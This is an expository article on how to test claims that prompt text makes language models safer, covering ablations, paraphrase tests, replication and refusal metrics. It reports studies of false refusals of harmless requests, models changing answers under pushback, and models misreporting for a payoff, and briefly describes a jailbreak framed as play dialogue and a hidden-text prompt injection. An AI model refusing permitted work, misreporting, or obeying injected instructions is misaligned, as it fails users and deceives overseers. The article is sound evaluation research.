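# Ablation and replication standards for prompt-based safety mitigations

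## What does a claim that a prompt makes a model safer assert?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. A *prompt-based mitigation* is text, or a sequence of prompts, that someone adds to a model's input to reduce an unwanted behaviour without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). For example, people who build products on these models often add instructions to answer only when sure, to avoid flattering the user, or to refuse requests for dangerous information. Researchers and companies often report that such additions work, and a reader who wants to check a report first has to know what it claims.

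Prompts are attractive because they avoid retraining, which takes data, computing power and access to the model's weights. Customers of a closed model do not have that access. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on standing instructions to models and found that researchers praised the instructions as cheap, easy to deploy and editable without retraining. The same papers contradicted one another on what the instructions achieve.

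In April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt change as a quick fix after an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the fix, which a third party had extracted, and found that the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. OpenAI wrote that the new prompt removed much of the harm, but gave no figure. Because the older model was back within about two days, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the prompt change from that of the rollback.

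### How added text reaches the model

A chat model receives more than the user types. Software assembles a list of messages, gives each a role that marks its origin, and turns the list into tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to process. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, had five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for whoever built the application, user, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a browser. When messages conflict, system messages outrank developer messages and both outrank user messages, though users may not know that system and developer messages exist.

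In most of the literature, a *system prompt* is the instructions that a developer places before the conversation, which the user usually does not see, whatever the provider calls the role. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. A deliberately simple classifier put about 5% of the classified words in the whole collection under safety policy and 58% under tools and protocols. So a one-sentence mitigation may be the whole system prompt in an experiment but sit among thousands of other words in a product.

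A *wrapper* is fixed text placed before the user's message, after it, or both. A well-known example is the suffix "Let's think step by step", which Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff added to reasoning questions when they retested published prompting techniques for *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024).

A multi-step procedure splits a task into stages. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had one model turn a user's assertion (e.g. that al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta) into a question, which a second model then answered. In their one-step variant, a single model did both.

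### Why the same prompt gives different answers

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. In theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, temperature zero should make the output the same every time.

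In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses varied because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum.

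Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that these disturbances are significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A model is therefore most likely to contradict its first answer on a second run when its token probabilities fall in that middle range. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compared ten runs per prompt at temperature zero and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero (*M-GATE*, 2026).

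### What testers count

A *hallucination* is false or unsupported content that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of responses with such content. A model can lower this rate by *abstention*, which means declining to answer because it does not know or because the question cannot be answered. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The hallucination rate should therefore be reported with the rate of needless abstention, which is the share of questions that the model declined but could have answered correctly.

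*Sycophancy* is a model's shifting its answer towards what the user seems to want, without new evidence. In an example from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a model correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician, the user doubts it without offering a reason, and the model switches to poet. Their rate is

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{answers right at first and wrong after the pushback}}{\text{answers right at first}}$$

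A model that never changes its mind gets the best possible score on this measure, zero. Ma and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving a reference note with the evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats independence from pressure and responsiveness to evidence as separate requirements, since one can improve at the other's expense. When Ma and colleagues trained a small Llama model to withstand pushback on a set of fact-checking questions, yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but justified correction also fell, by about 50 points. A prompt doesn't change the weights as this training did, but it can also reduce justified correction, and the reduction will go unnoticed if nobody measures it.

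A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. For example, a model may refuse a request for bomb-making instructions but supply them when asked to write them as dialogue for a play. A *prompt injection* diverts a model from the user's task through instructions hidden in material the model reads. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page that contains invisible text instructing the model to email the user's contact list to a stranger. For both, testers report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a large test that ran the same 2,622 attacks against each of 100 system prompts on one small Google model. A fixed list of attacks measures how well a defence handles known attacks. In an *adaptive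 evaluation*, the attackers know about the defence and adjust to it.

Refusing everything would bring the attack success rate to zero, so here the companion is *false refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request (how to kill a frozen computer process, say). Two quantities from signal detection theory put both kinds of refusal together. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

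$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*Discriminability*, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The *criterion*, $c$, measures how readily the model refuses requests of either kind, with lower values meaning more refusals. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests, and adding a warning sentence to the prompt raises these rates to 95% and 20%. Attacks now succeed a quarter as often. But $d'$ stays at about 2.5 while $c$ falls from 0.4 to −0.4, so the warning has made the model refuse more readily without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

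### One claim, taken apart

A company might announce that "adding this sentence cuts sycophancy from 30% to 20%." This example is invented, but claims of this form are common. Both percentages depend on seven things, most of which the announcement leaves out.

The claim comes closest to specifying the *exact text*, but it still leaves open whether the sentence goes in the system prompt or in a wrapper, and whether it stands alone or follows pages of other instructions. Neumann and colleagues note that a choice as small as "must" or "should" can affect how models respond, though how much wording matters in general has to be measured. When Vaugrante and colleagues could not find the original wording of a technique, they had to write their own from its description.

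A claim also applies to a particular version of a model, and one product name can cover several versions. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and the April 2025 update changed the behaviour that the invented claim is about. Naming a *model snapshot*, which is a fixed and dated version, makes clear what was tested. Without a snapshot, test dates help, and Vaugrante and colleagues give theirs (6 to 17 June 2024).

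*Settings* include the temperature, the limit on answer length and whether the model reasons before it answers. They also include whether the tester uses an app or the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. A sentence tested through the API will therefore appear alongside different text in the app.

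The *test items* can change the result more than the mitigation does. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published benchmarks of sycophancy, and each counts a different behavior: giving up a correct answer, echoing the user's opinions, or protecting the user's self-image. Results also vary within a single kind of test. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven models judge short moral stories, replayed the exchanges with one line of pushback, and subtracted the changes of verdict that occurred without that line. A fairly confident contrary opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, while a hedged challenge that named no alternative moved it by 4.7. The hedged challenge had the larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, moving it by 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the contrary opinion. The contrary opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points over all the stories,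 but by 91.7 on the ten where its own verdicts had split nearly evenly. A tester could therefore raise or lower the company's 30% substantially by choosing different stories.

A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, must also decide which responses are sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher sycophancy ratings than GPT-5 to the same responses. Their mitigations still performed better after they adjusted for this difference, so a comparison can hold even when the grader is severe, but an absolute figure such as 20% depends more on which grader was used.

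The *comparison condition* is the setup that produced the 30%. It could be the company's existing product or one of the minimal prompts listed in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), such as an empty system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." or "Respond to the user." The baseline can also include answer changes that pushback didn't cause. Huang and Zhang's control deletes the user's pushback but keeps the request to answer again, and in part of their arithmetic test Haiku 4.5 still changed as many as 26% of its answers. If the company's 30% includes such changes, its sentence may have made the model's answers more stable without making the model any less deferential.

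The last part of the claim is the *range of intended use*. The company may mean that the prompt makes this model snapshot safer on these test items, or that it makes chatbots safer in general. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy in conversations about hobbies and relationships than in medical ones, so a figure from one mix of topics may not hold for another. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, want developers to test for both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and to repeat the tests whenever the prompt or its setting changes.

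### Four tests and the explanations they exclude

Suppose the company now supplies all seven, and used enough items that the ten-point drop is unlikely to be due to luck. The result is then well described, but it still has several possible explanations, and only some of them would justify putting the sentence into a product.

Any extra text might have had the same effect as the mitigation prompt. An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of the intervention to test whether the effect depends on it. The best replacement is a *control prompt*, which matches the mitigation in length, format and number of steps but lacks its active instruction. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced a family of odd failures in Claude models, but without a control prompt, the reduction could be due to either the detailed instructions or the added context.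 Dubois and colleagues included a control that kept everything except the rewriting step, and rewriting outperformed it.

The effect might also depend on the prompt's exact wording. A *paraphrase test* repeats the experiment with reworded prompts that keep the meaning. Huang and Zhang settled on a new wording for each of their pushback lines and ran it on 80 new stories. The models again ranked differently under opinions and under challenges, though the contrast was somewhat weaker. The same design can be used to test a mitigating sentence.

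The sentence may also work only because of a quirk in one model snapshot, and testing it on other models checks for this. An effect that appears on one model but not the next can still be real, but it supports a narrower claim, and anyone who relies on it has to check again after each update.

The remaining possible explanations are choices or mistakes by the original team. The team may have tried twenty sentences and reported the best, made a mistake in the code, or graded borderline answers generously. Independent replication, in which other people repeat the experiment, guards against these problems, provided that those people do not reuse the same code and grader.

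### Reproduction and replication

Repeating a study can mean reproducing it or replicating it, a distinction Vaugrante and colleagues adopt from Peng. *Reproduction* means re-analysing the original data, or rerunning the original code, to check a reported result, and *replication* means collecting new data to test an earlier finding. Recounting the company's stored responses would be a reproduction. It could expose an error in the grading script, but if the set of questions was unrepresentative, the recount would give the same misleading answer. The distinction is less clear when the code queries a live model, because a rerun then produces new responses and amounts to a small replication.

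A *direct replication* uses the same prompt, model snapshot, settings, items and grader as the original study. A *conceptual replication* changes the items, models or wording to test whether the finding still holds. Vaugrante and colleagues describe their experiments as conceptual because they used different tasks and models from the original studies and, in some cases, slightly different wording. If a conceptual replication fails, the original result may have been wrong, or it may have been right but narrower than its authors thought. A direct replication can help decide which, but only while the provider still offers the snapshot.

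## How much do results change when only the wording changes?

To interpret a paraphrase test, a reader needs to know how much models' behaviour usually changes when only the wording of a prompt does. Researchers first measured this on accuracy tests, where every question has a known answer, and found very large effects. The models they tested are now several generations old, and researchers have since disputed how much of the effect came from the models.

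### The first measurements

The mildest way to alter a prompt is to change its layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only layout details such as capital letters, spacing and list numbering (e.g. whether a label reads "Answer:" or "ANSWER:"). They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 tasks and recorded the *spread*, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, it reached 76. Format also sometimes changed which model scored higher: when either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time.

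Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, collected about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. In the instruction for a task that required writing a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average of its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. A score obtained with the published wording may therefore overstate how well the same instruction works when other people phrase it differently.

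Average scores can stay level while individual answers change. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore scored each question separately. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the model answers correctly under prompt $i$ and 0 when it does not, the sensitivity of one question over $n$ prompts is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|$$

This measure is the share of prompt pairs on which the model is right once and wrong once. A model that succeeds under 11 of 12 prompts gives different results on 11 of the 66 pairs, for a score of 0.17. On a set of programming problems, the average was 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.07 for Llama 3 70B, which solved fewer problems. GPT-4o often solved hard problems under only some prompts, whereas Llama tended to fail them under every prompt. Some of the 12 prompts also added a role or emotional encouragement, so these figures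 may overstate the effect of wording alone.

### Is the model sensitive, or the grading?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid grading produced much of the reported sensitivity. Exact string matching marks a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected, and some prompts elicit unexpected forms more often than others. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on two of their three benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability, a method Hua and colleagues also criticise.

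Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared rigid grading with a judge model that was given the correct answer and checked whether the response meant the same thing. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates for Google's Gemma 2 was 28 points under rigid grading and half a point under the judge. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 under rigid grading to 0.92 under the judge. On mathematics problems, where the grading program already recognised equivalent expressions, scores were stable under both methods.

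This is strong evidence about averages, but the same paper's data are less reassuring about single questions. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and only 73% of the questions had answers that were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 52% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Hua and colleagues take these numbers as a sign of stability, but on about a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right. These changes don't show up in the average when gains and losses cancel out. That matters little for ranking models, but someone testing safety needs to know which harmful request got through.

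A judge model also has its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 judge prompts for six features, such as length and choice of verb, and found that none of these features consistently made different models agree more on scores. A better grader removes one source of error, but nobody has found a wording that makes a judge reliable in general.

In newer models, the effect of wording depends heavily on the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no added prompt, with an expert persona, or with a fixed answer format. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0% under all three, and GPT-5 was similarly steady. However, these conditions differ in more than wording, and a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. *AlienBench* (2026), which has judge models score how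 structurally novel a response is, worded its request in six ways. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 points depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude led under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under two. Wording therefore still affects scores on an open-ended task that doesn't rely on rigid answer matching, though a reworded request for something novel may also ask for something slightly different. Flattery and refusal appear in free text, so tests of them probably resemble *AlienBench* more than the law questions.

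### Summaries over a set of wordings

Once a tester has results for several wordings, the choice of summary can decide which mitigation looks better. Let $r_i$ be the rate of unwanted behaviour under wording $i$ of $n$. The usual summaries are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_i r_i - \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_i r_i$$

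In a hypothetical example, a model flatters users in 30% of test conversations, and a developer tries to reduce this with two prompt sentences, A and B, each worded five ways.

| Sentence | Rate under each wording (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10, 11, 32 | 14 | 9.1 | 24 | 32 |
| B | 17, 18, 18, 18, 19 | 18 | 0.6 | 2 | 19 |

A has the better mean, but B does better on the other three measures. One wording of A does worse than no mitigation. A paper that reported only the best wording of each would show 8% against 17% and make A look like the obvious choice.

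A may well be the right choice for a developer who will ship one fixed text. The developer can use the 8% wording, but should first confirm the figure on new test items, because the lowest of five measured rates is partly due to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best wording's score for this purpose, checked on new items, and the mean for judging a model's robustness. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B's accuracy was 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. A researcher who claims that "telling a model not to flatter works" is making a claim about many wordings, so they have to report the mean and the spread.

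The worst case matters more for the wording of requests, because users choose that wording. As a tester adds wordings, the spread can only widen and the worst case can only get worse, so both are hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings the tester tried.

### When the request is reworded

Safety researchers have mostly reworded the user's request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original English and in four other forms: an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The English paraphrase changed the rate of harmful compliance by about five percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and by less than two for the other four models.

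But different requests drew harmful help in different forms. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 5.4% of requests in their original wording, and on 12.4% in at least one of the five forms. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 14.9% to 27.8%. This measure, the *union*, is stricter than the worst case in the table above because it counts a request as a failure if any form of it draws harmful help. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two models and found no new failures, so random variation does not explain the increase for those two. The union includes translations, so it is weak evidence about the effect of English rewording alone.

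The same changes of form also made models refuse harmless requests. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in their original form but refused in another. *Mood Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in grammar. Models most often refused harmful requests phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%), and they also most often refused harmless requests in those forms (25% and 30%). In signal detection terms, these forms seem to lower the criterion (the model refuses more of everything), which would look like better safety in a test with only harmful requests.

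Overall refusal rates can hide inconsistent responses to similar prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) rewrote 2,000 harmless but risky-looking prompts five times each. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of them, about 4.7%. But their measure classed 41% of Mistral's refusals as severely inconsistent with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure combines differences in the models' internal representations and token probabilities, so it is an indirect guide to what a user would notice.

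A persona, a line that assigns the model an identity, can matter too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 personas with nine versions of the task prompt on 16 open models. When asked to rate how offensive a text is, the models falsely refused 14.7% of the time on average, with rates from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B. Newer Llama and Qwen models almost never refused. Gemma 2 9B still refused 13% of the time, and the personas caused nearly all of those refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any response that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, the kind of rigid matching that Hua and colleagues warn about.

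In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested hallucination by giving 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfil as stated, for instance because they name a software package that does not exist. Models made something up in 64% of cases when the request was for internal documentation, and in 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. But each request appeared in only one of ten such frames, so the frames differ in their requests as well as their wording. The frames ranked in the same order after the authors adjusted for the type of request. Running every request in every frame would separate the effect of the wording from that of the requests.

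Some seemingly small edits change what a prompt is about. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) measured which pronouns six open models connect with physical attributes such as a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, and minimal edits to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias. Adding a mention of gender changes more than the wording, but the result still undermines bias scores based on a single prompt.

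A test prompt may also stop being representative once it is published, because it can enter the training data of later models. One published scenario puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information. Across 200 rewordings of it, each run 100 times per model, Claude Sonnet 4 never assisted with the trade. Llama 3.3 assisted in more than 85% of runs on the published text and about 1% on shorter versions. Training on the published text and prompt length are both possible explanations, since rewordings about as long as the original also had higher rates of assistance. Either way, a mitigation tested only on the published scenario would get a score that holds for few other prompts.

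### Rewording the mitigation

None of these safety experiments reworded a mitigation, so they cannot show whether "Do not flatter the user" works where "Avoid flattery" fails. Rewording the test items answers a different question. A mitigation's effect is the difference between the rates of unwanted behavior with and without it, and rewording the items can shift both rates together. If the rate drops from 30% to 20% with one phrasing of the items and from 15% to 5% with another, the benchmark is sensitive to wording, but the mitigation's effect is 10 percentage points in both cases. Rewording the mitigation changes only the rate with the mitigation. A full test runs every version of the mitigation, plus the baseline, on every version of the items. Items in sycophancy tests need particular care because turning a user's assertion into a question can itself reduce flattery.

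*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) comes close to the experiment that a mitigation claim needs. It tested how models in bargaining and sales tasks respond to five levels of instruction, ranging from prohibiting manipulation to permitting it. Its authors wrote one formal and one conversational alternative for each level and checked that neither added a reward or a penalty. They set three pass criteria before running anything, and all three were met. On both tasks, the effect of the instructions stayed within 20% of its original size.

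A second experiment shows why the rule should come first. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) tested whether models misreport what they see when a sentence in the prompt gives them a payoff for it, and whether they do so more when the scene is given as text than as an image. The researchers reworded the payoff sentence five ways. They decided beforehand to call the gap between text and image robust if the average effect held and at least four wordings were significant on the smaller of two Qwen models. Exactly four were, with an average gap of 29 points. The larger model showed no gap under any wording. If the researchers had set the threshold afterwards, readers could not tell whether it had been chosen to fit the results.

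It also helps to compare the variation between wordings with the effect under study. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) made this comparison for models that simulate human participants in experiments. With DeepSeek V3.2 on one experiment, scores spanned 13.3 points across three wordings of a single design and 24.4 points across four different designs. With Mistral Nemo on another experiment, the ranges were 2.4 and 3.2 points, so changing the wording mattered almost as much as changing the design.

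### Building a set of paraphrases

Testing the effect of wording starts with listing what must stay the same, including the behaviour the mitigation asks for, when it applies, and how strongly it is put. "Answer only if you are sure" and "If you are unsure, say so and give your best guess" both deal with uncertainty, but only the first asks for abstention. Length and position in the prompt should also stay roughly constant, or the test will mix their effects with that of wording.

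A language model can then draft the paraphrases, but models trained for safety often refuse to reword harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues therefore machine-translated their requests into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back.

Automatic similarity scores are a weak check on meaning. Anonto and colleagues accepted rewrites with similarity scores as low as 0.60 out of 1, which lets through sentences that are merely related. In *ProSA*, every batch of model-written paraphrases had an automatic score between 0.93 and 0.95, yet human annotators found that 8% to 12% of the sampled rewrites had changed the meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues checked paraphrases by hand and rejected 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another. They found that leaving the bad ones in barely changed how models ranked, and concluded that hand-checking may be unnecessary. That is reasonable for average scores, but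 a single faulty paraphrase can determine the worst-case score.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose whom to protect first, uses a stricter procedure that others could copy. Its authors told the rewriting model which elements to keep, including the numbers and the order of the options, and forbade new hazards or moral rules. Two judge models independently compared each rewrite with its original, and an objection from either excluded it. Of 285 rewrites, 262 passed, and the authors read a sample of 50 themselves. They excluded rewrites without regard to the tested models' answers, so they could not discard one for giving an awkward result.

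A model's results can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so some of the difference between paraphrases is noise. To account for this, *Ajar* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, reruns each defence once with reworded tasks and once with identical ones. If the score changes by six points with the reworded tasks and four with the identical ones, *Ajar* would attribute two points to the wording.

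Researchers have not agreed on how many paraphrases to test. On the science questions, Hua and colleagues got about the same stability figures from 12 templates as from more than 100. Zhou and colleagues found that three of their five forms, chosen at random, revealed 85% of the failures found with all five, though that figure applies only to their set. Others need the exact texts to repeat a test. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) prints its prompts in full, with digital fingerprints that match the records of its runs, and limits its findings to the wordings it tested.

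## How can one tell which part of a prompt does the work?

Rewording a mitigation keeps its content the same. To find out whether the content matters, and which part of it, a tester has to remove or replace some of it.

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which cut sycophancy from 30% to 20%, used this sentence: "If the user disagrees with you, change your answer only for new evidence." The baseline is everything the model would receive in the product except that sentence. If the product has a system prompt of several thousand words, an empty prompt is the wrong baseline, because the product will never use the sentence without those words.

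The next step is to test a control prompt, such as "If the user requests a list, put each item on a new line." Like the mitigation, it has 13 words and joins a condition to an instruction, but it has nothing to do with disagreement. If sycophancy is 30% at baseline, 26% with the control and 20% with the mitigation, then four points of the ten-point reduction come from adding any sentence of this kind, and only six come from the instruction about evidence. Any control could itself affect sycophancy, so it is worth running two or three. If their results differ by six points, a six-point advantage over one of them is weak evidence that the instruction about evidence has an effect of its own.

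### Taking a longer prompt apart

When a mitigation has several parts, the usual method is to remove one part at a time and measure how much worse the result gets. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) gives an example with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software. The study trained an agent to use no more access than a task needs, then tested whether this restraint depended on reminders in the prompt, using 206 tasks and 1,648 runs per prompt for each model. Removing the reminders only slightly lowered the share of runs that were both successful and safe for the untrained model, from 61.65% to 60.92%, and left it at 97.63% for the trained model.

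A one-line prompt lowered the untrained model's score further, to 57.95%. But that prompt also lacked the instructions for using the interface, and their absence probably caused part of the drop. Cutting a prompt down to one line is therefore a poor ablation.

The combined score also hides an increase in the behavior the reminders were meant to prevent. Runs that succeeded but used too much access rose from 0.73% with the full prompt to 0.97% without the reminders and 1.46% with one line. These are about 12, 16 and 24 runs, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

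Leaving out one part at a time can mislead when parts depend on each other. Running each part alone is the complementary test, and a *factorial design* covers both tests by running every combination. In the invented table below, each of two pairs of sentences reduces sycophancy from 30% to 18%. In the dependent pair, A is "Before you reply, check whether the user has offered new evidence" and B is "If there is none, keep your answer." A alone gives no instruction for what to do after the check, and B alone leaves "none" unexplained. In the duplicate pair, A is "Do not flatter the user" and B is "Avoid flattery."

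| Sentences in the prompt | Dependent pair: sycophancy (%) | Duplicate pair: sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| A only | 30 | 19 |
| B only | 29 | 19 |
| Both | 18 | 18 |

A tester who tried each of the dependent sentences, A and B, on its own would discard both as useless. Removing them one at a time from the full prompt gives the opposite impression: sycophancy rises by 11 points without A and by 12 without B, a total of 23 points, although the whole prompt lowers it by only 12. With the duplicate pair, removing either sentence raises sycophancy by one point. If a developer concluded that neither was needed and deleted both, sycophancy would return to 30%.

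The *interaction* measures how far the effect of one sentence depends on the other. Writing $r_{AB}$ for the rate with both sentences, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rates with one, and $r_0$ for the rate with neither, it is

$$I = (r_{AB} - r_B) - (r_A - r_0)$$

For the dependent pair, $I = (18 - 29) - (30 - 30) = -11$, so A lowers sycophancy by 11 points more when B is present. For the duplicate pair, $I = (18 - 19) - (19 - 30) = 10$, so A lowers it by 10 points less when B is present. A positive value can also arise because a rate cannot fall below zero. If two sentences each cut a rate from 30% to 5% on their own, adding the second to the first can cut it by at most 5 more points, not another 25.

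Factorial designs get large quickly. Each part is either in or out, so $k$ parts give $2^k$ combinations. Three parts need only eight, which are the baseline, the full prompt, each part alone and each part left out. Ten parts need 1,024. To reduce the number, a tester can start by treating related sentences as blocks, then split up only the blocks that matter. Statisticians also use *fractional* designs, which run a chosen subset of the combinations but make some interactions impossible to tell apart.

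In any design, every condition should use the same test items, and the tester should mix the conditions in random order instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, a change on the provider's servers during the test could look like an effect of the prompt. Replacing a part of the prompt with control text of the same length is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the prompt and moves everything that follows.

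### Methods with several steps

Some mitigations have the model draft an answer, criticise the draft and then revise it. This takes three model calls instead of the baseline's one. The extra calls might help regardless of their content, because the model produces more text before its final answer and gets another chance to correct mistakes.

A fair control for a critique-and-revise procedure uses the same number of model calls and about the same number of tokens. In one such control, the model summarises its draft instead of criticising it, then revises as before. If the summary works as well as the critique, the benefit comes from the second attempt. Another control generates three independent answers within the same limits and takes the most common one, which shows whether the procedure is better than asking three times. Token counts will not match exactly because output length varies,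 so testers should report them for every condition.

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used a matched control of this kind in their sycophancy experiments. If a self-checking method also lets the model search the web, the experiment needs a control without the search tool. Otherwise, researchers may credit the checking with effects that came from the search results.

### Better judgement or more refusals

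An ablation can show that a sentence changes refusals without showing whether the change is an improvement. Signal detection theory helps here by treating the model as if it gave each request a danger score and refused every request above some cutoff. The model need not contain such a score, but the assumption helps organise its errors. Scores for harmless requests form one bell curve, and scores for harmful requests form another, higher on the scale. The curves overlap, so any cutoff lets through some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones.

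Discriminability, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Here $H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses.

Suppose a model without an added prompt refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Since $z(0.80) = 0.84$ and $z(0.10) = -1.28$, $d'$ is 2.12 and $c$ is 0.22. The table compares two invented safety prompts.

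| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Prompt P | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Prompt Q | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

P has only moved the cutoff, like the warning sentence in the earlier example. It halved the share of harmful requests that get through but doubled the share of harmless requests that are refused. A test with only harmful requests misses the second change, so P and Q both score 90% and both appear to improve safety. How bad P's tradeoff is depends on the traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 requests P stops ten more harmful ones and turns away 9,990 more harmless ones.

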